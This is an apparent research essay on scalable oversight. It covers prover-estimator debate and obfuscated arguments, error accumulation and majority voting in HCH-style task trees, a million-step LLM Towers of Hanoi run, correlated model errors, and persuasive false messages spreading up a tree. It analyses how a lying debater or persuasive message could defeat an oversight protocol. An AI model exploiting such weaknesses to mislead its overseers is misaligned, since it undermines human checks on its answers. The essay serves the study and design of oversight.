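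Suppose Alice lies that a number is prime and divides the possible factors into four ranges, claiming that each contains no factor. Assume that exactly one range does contain a factor. Bob can say that it is equally likely to be any of the four, so each of Alice's subclaims has a 75 per cent chance of being true. Alice might pick one and say that 75 per cent is too low. She gains 0.25 the three times in four that she is right and loses 0.75 the other time, so on average she gains nothing unless she knows where the factor is.

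If Alice is honest and Bob lies, Bob has to start telling the truth at some level or face the human judge at the bottom. The rewards grow at each level, so what Alice wins at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can counter any lying Alice without using too much more computation than she does. However, the size of his strategy in their proof includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each step can have only a few subclaims.

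For an honest Alice to win, she must also be able to answer every question that appears in her argument, and the argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, at every step, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ times ε when each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning a quarter of those favourable studies would remove the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 in this case. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

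Bob can still win against an unstable argument, so a liar gains nothing by using one. The protocol will also reject true arguments that are unstable, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

Elizabeth Barnes praised the technical work in Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, but said in the comments that it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. She had always seen the difficulty as accepting long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She read the 2025 definition of stability as excluding any proof in which every step has to be correct.

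The corrected definition allows such proofs, but the guarantee then takes far more work. If a conclusion needs both of two subclaims, ρ is 2. An honest Alice can count on an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate of depth d, so Bob has to keep a liar's gains well below that. In the theorem, his work grows with the inverse square of the gain he allows, which contributes a factor of ρ^(2(d+1)). With ρ = 2 and a depth of 10, this factor is about 4 million, while the whole argument has only 1,024 claims at the bottom, so checking them all would take less work. If either subclaim is enough by itself, ρ is 1 and the factor disappears.

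The protocol therefore helps most with arguments that have several independent lines of evidence. For long proofs in which every step matters, obfuscation still limits trees small enough to run in practice. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that a stable argument can be built from enough independent evidence, but they don't know how often such evidence exists. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent evidence.

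An experiment on this wouldn't need a deep tree. Experts could write honest arguments for 50 difficult questions, and other experts could count how many would fail if a single step were wrong. If most of the arguments would still hold, obfuscation would be much less of a problem for questions of that kind.

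## Does success in a small tree show that a very large one would work?

A small tree that answers a question correctly shows that someone can split that question into pieces, and that the particular people in the experiment could handle the pieces. But HCH involves enormous trees, and a mistake that almost never occurs in a tree of 13 nodes may be practically certain to occur somewhere in a tree of 88,000.

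### Successes that prove less than they seem to

Sometimes a group succeeds without dividing up the problem. Suppose each of 13 relay players has a 10 per cent chance of ignoring the notes and solving the whole puzzle in her ten minutes. The chain then succeeds 75 per cent of the time. A longer chain would succeed more often, and an experimenter who looked only at the scores might think the extra handovers were the reason.

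The task may also be unusually easy to split, like adding up a receipt, or the experimenter may have supplied the split, as Ought's experts did for the claim trees. Wentworth complained in 2022 that a popular introductory course on AI safety covered problem factorization with two papers whose decent results came from picking tasks that split easily and building the splits in by hand.

An experimenter can deal with most of these problems by letting the workers split the questions, choosing the questions at random, and checking that nobody who saw a whole question could have answered it alone in the time allowed. It is much harder to find out whether a larger tree would also succeed.

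### How errors add up, and how voting removes them

Suppose each worker is right 95 per cent of the time, and the top answer is right only if every worker is right. A tree of 13 nodes then succeeds about 51 per cent of the time (0.95¹³), and a tree of 364 nodes succeeds about once in 130 million attempts.

That assumption is harsh, because workers higher up sometimes catch bad replies. If they caught four in five, each node would in effect be 99 per cent reliable. The small tree would then succeed 88 per cent of the time, but the larger one only 2.6 per cent.

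The weakest-link rule in Ought's claim trees has the same weakness. If a sound step passes 95 per cent of the time, a sound depth-5 argument with 150 steps passes about once in 2,200 tries. Deeper trees would therefore reject nearly everything unless each step were judged much more accurately.

The usual remedy is ensembling, with a majority vote at each node. If seven independent voters are each right 95 per cent of the time, the vote fails only when at least four of them are wrong, which happens at about one node in 5,200. The table gives the share of trees in which every node is right.

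| Votes per node | 13 nodes | 364 nodes | 88,573 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | almost none | almost none |
| 3 | 91% | 7% | almost none |
| 7 | 99.7% | 93% | almost none |
| 13 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 91% |

The tree in the last column is 243 times as large as the one before it, but it needs fewer than twice as many votes per node to be about as reliable. So mistakes are no great threat to a large tree, as long as they are random and people can vote on the work.

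Voting is easy when the answer is a number, but Christiano pointed out that it is harder for open-ended tasks such as choosing subquestions. Suppose a task has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each worker picks among them at random. No answer wins a majority, and if the workers can't recognise each other's good answers, the chance of ending up with the bad one stays at 1 per cent. He suggested that three workers talk, each propose an answer, and then vote for every proposal they approve of. This works only if people can recognise a good set of subquestions that they didn't think of themselves, which is at least easier than finding one.

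### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the best demonstration of voting over a long task. The workers were AI models, and the task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs this takes 1,048,575 moves.

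Each move was a separate job for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its input was the previous move and the current position of the discs, and its output was the next move and the new position. Unlike a relay player with ten pages of notes, the model never had to read the history of the task.

For each move, the software collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

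1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p at 0.95 and a lead of six votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 47 million moves. A chain of a million moves would then succeed about 98 per cent of the time and use fewer than seven votes per move on average. The model's error rate was far below 5 per cent, so Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three votes, and their system got every move right.

This is strong evidence that small errors don't have to ruin a long process. It is much weaker evidence that hard problems can be split up, because the researchers did the splitting themselves when they decided what counted as a step and gave every worker the full strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone. A few lines of code could follow the same rule. Meyerson and colleagues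 say that they tested execution rather than insight, and they leave open whether some important problems have no such split, or none that anyone could feasibly find.

They also tried a smaller experiment that looks more like HCH. Models had to multiply two large numbers, and this time the models chose how to split the problem. Some proposed ways to turn it into two simpler problems and combine the results, and others voted on the proposals. The system then split the simpler problems in the same way, down to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. However, there is a known method for breaking up long multiplication, which children learn at school, and nobody has a similar method for deciding whether a contract is fair.

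### When the voters make the same mistake

Suppose one node in 200 contains a trap that fools nearly everyone, and votes remove every other error. A tree of 13 nodes still succeeds 94 per cent of the time, but a tree of 364 nodes succeeds only 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters doesn't help. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows the general rule for voting among repeated answers from one model. As the number of votes increases, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one.

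Even in the Hanoi run, one move was especially error-prone and needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The position listed each peg's discs from bottom to top, and the model sometimes mistook disc 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disc and proposed an illegal move. The two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print give the same move but different new positions, so the software counted them as separate answers. If the model had given the same wrong position more consistently, that answer would have been harder to outvote.

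Models often agree on the wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Using more accurate models as workers won't necessarily solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they share more of their errors.

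People also make the same mistakes as each other. Ought's judges, for example, overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false arguments they accepted. Some true claims got high ratings from nearly everyone, but no false claim got uniformly low ones.

In a very simple case reported in *Programming with Human Computation*, Little (2011) paid people online to copy out handwriting from medical insurance forms, one box at a time, and accepted an answer once two people had typed exactly the same thing. On one form, pairs of workers agreed on 1957 as a person's birth year in one box and 1952 in another, so at least one pair was wrong. The handwritten 2 looked like a 7, and workers who saw only one box could not compare it with the other.

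Voters also stop being independent if they see each other's answers. Little gave people blurred passages of text to decipher. For each of 12 passages, 16 people worked alone and 16 others worked in sequence, each seeing the earlier guesses. One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house." An early worker misread this as an offer of help, and later workers chose words to fit that reading. After 16 people, the text began "Please do ask about anything you need me", and only 30 per cent of the words were right. Several people who worked alone had read the same passage almost perfectly.

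The sequence didn't always do worse. On a passage about killer whales, people who saw earlier guesses got nearly every word, while the combined guesses of people who worked alone were mostly nonsense. Over all 12 passages, the sequences got 65 per cent of the words right and people working alone got 62 per cent, not a significant difference. Seeing earlier work can help, but it makes the 16 people's opinions less independent, so an experimenter can't count them as 16 separate votes.

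This problem is most severe in HCH, because identical copies of Hugh who get the same question in the same words will give the same answer, so taking a vote among seven of them adds nothing. Christiano distinguishes a rare random lapse, which an ensemble can outvote, from a situation that reliably misleads a person. If a clever argument fools one copy of Hugh, it will fool ten. Hugh could ask the question in seven different ways, much as Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording a model's instructions, but this protects him only from errors that depend on the wording.

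### How much testing would a node need?

Ought wanted robust guarantees at each step before making its trees deeper. How much testing this takes depends on the size of the tree the guarantee covers.

Suppose an experimenter wants a tree of 364 nodes to succeed 90 per cent of the time, with every node needed. Each node may fail with probability at most

1 − 0.9^(1/364) = 0.00029,

or about once in 3,450 tries. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher, she needs n trials without a single error, where

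(1 − 0.00029)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

This gives just under 10,400 trials. If one trial fails, she needs about 16,400. If seven people vote at each node, 10,400 trials take nearly 73,000 pieces of work.

Testing the nodes separately takes about as much labour as testing whole trees. She could be equally confident if 29 whole trees of 364 nodes all succeeded, and those trees contain about as many nodes as she would have to test separately. Separate trials are easier to organise, but testing whole trees also reveals faults in how the nodes fit together.

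If the voters are independent, she needs far fewer trials. After 53 correct single judgements in a row, she can be 95 per cent confident that one worker errs less than 5.5 per cent of the time. Seven such workers voting at each node would then be enough for a 90 per cent success rate. The assumption of independence replaces more than 10,000 trials, so the conclusion depends on it being true.

Meyerson and colleagues took a version of this shortcut. They estimated the error rate from 10,000 random moves and used it to calculate the lead in votes they needed. As a sensible check, they ran the sample twice and found no move that the model got wrong both times. But a sample of 10,000 had only about a 1 per cent chance of including the move that later needed 18 votes. The shortcut worked, but a move that was slightly harder for the model could have made the whole run fail without ever appearing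 in the sample.

The trials also have to resemble the work in the large tree. Most nodes in a deep tree answer questions that somebody wrote four or five levels down, and a tree of depth 2 never produces such questions. They may be simpler than the questions in the test, or they may be garbled after passing through so many people. If they are garbled, even thousands of perfect answers to clear questions would be little evidence that people can answer them well.

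### Messages that spread because they persuade

Wentworth also worries about errors that spread up the tree because they are persuasive. In his example, a worker far down ignores her question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the argument is persuasive, the worker above passes it on, whether or not it is true. A worker who receives two such messages is more likely to pass on the more persuasive one. This can happen even if nobody in the tree has bad intentions. If workers hide evidence against their own answers, as Wentworth expects, those answers become more convincing and are passed further up.

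Suppose one node in a million produces such a message. A tree of 364 nodes has about one chance in 2,700 of containing one, and an experimenter who ran a thousand of these trees would probably never see one. A tree of 88,573 nodes has about an 8.5 per cent chance. The tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents that Shah had in mind would contain more than 10²⁴ such messages.

Most of these messages start a long way from the top, and each worker on the path has a chance to stop them. Say that every worker asks two subquestions, and that a worker who receives such a message passes it on with probability f. If x is the chance that a reply from the level below contains one, the chance that her own answer does is

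1 − (1 − fx)²,

plus the one in a million that she starts one herself. The table gives the chance that a message of this kind reaches the top answer.

| Depth | Workers pass on 40% | Workers pass on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 410,000 | 1 in 275,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 100 | 1 in 200,000 | more than 1 in 2 |

The danger grows with depth if f is above 50 per cent and levels off if it is below, because each extra level doubles the number of places where a message can start and multiplies its chance of surviving by f. With ten subquestions per worker, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

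Running trees of depth 2 and waiting for false messages to appear would not distinguish the two columns. But an experimenter can measure f directly by planting persuasive false messages among the replies workers receive and counting how many they pass on. This requires a few hundred people but no deep tree. The main weakness is that she has to write the messages herself. A huge tree would filter far more messages than she could invent, and the ones that got through would be more likely to be passed on than hers.

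A message that survives many retellings would probably look more like ordinary human nature, greatly exaggerated, than like hypnotic nonsense. In another discussion of HCH, a commenter argued that a strange pattern which brainwashes its reader would be fragile, because a slightly garbled copy would lose its effect. If so, experiments could reasonably start with planted messages that rely on urgency, fear or flattery.

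One reply to Wentworth was to choose H carefully, for example by making H a small team of people who know about this danger. Wentworth thought that copies of himself would watch for such messages and probably wouldn't fall for them, though he wasn't confident, and he was far more pessimistic about most other people. In the table's terms, choosing H well lowers f. It has to stay below the turning point for the most persuasive message that the tree can produce, but it doesn't have to reach zero.

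Another suggestion was to put H in a laboratory, so that he could check many of the answers by experiment. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about that. If workers pass on 60 per cent of the messages and experiments then expose half of those, only 30 per cent get through at each level, and the danger stops growing. But Wentworth also expected people to avoid tests they think their answers will fail. And some questions, such as how an AI system more capable than any existing one would behave, may be impossible to test safely.

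Shah agreed that this kind of selection could be a major problem, but he didn't think there was good real-world evidence that it alone makes teams of agents not worth having. Ordinary organisations are fairly shallow, though, so evidence from them may not apply to a tree with 100 levels.

### Strategies that only a large tree can afford

A small tree can also make a large one look worse than it would be, because a small experiment may have too few workers for several to vote on each node's answer. An experimenter with 13 workers can assign one to each node of a 13-node tree, or all 13 to a single node. If her tree succeeds half the time with one worker per node, the larger organisation she cares about could have seven workers vote at each node and do far better.

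A commenter took this much further, asking Wentworth what would happen if 90 or 99 per cent of the work in HCH went into overseeing the rest, by designing incentives, inspecting other workers' reasoning and training them to think more clearly. No company could afford that, but HCH would not have to pay its copies of Hugh. Wentworth answered that HCH would have to do this extra work too, and that designing good oversight seems about as hard as the alignment problem.

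His objection applies more to inventing the oversight than to carrying it out. An experimenter could test the carrying out now by planting errors in a tree of depth 2, assigning half the workers to look for them, and comparing the result with a tree in which the same labour goes to extra votes. If the inspectors find errors that all the voters miss, extra workers in a large tree can do something useful that a majority vote can't replace.
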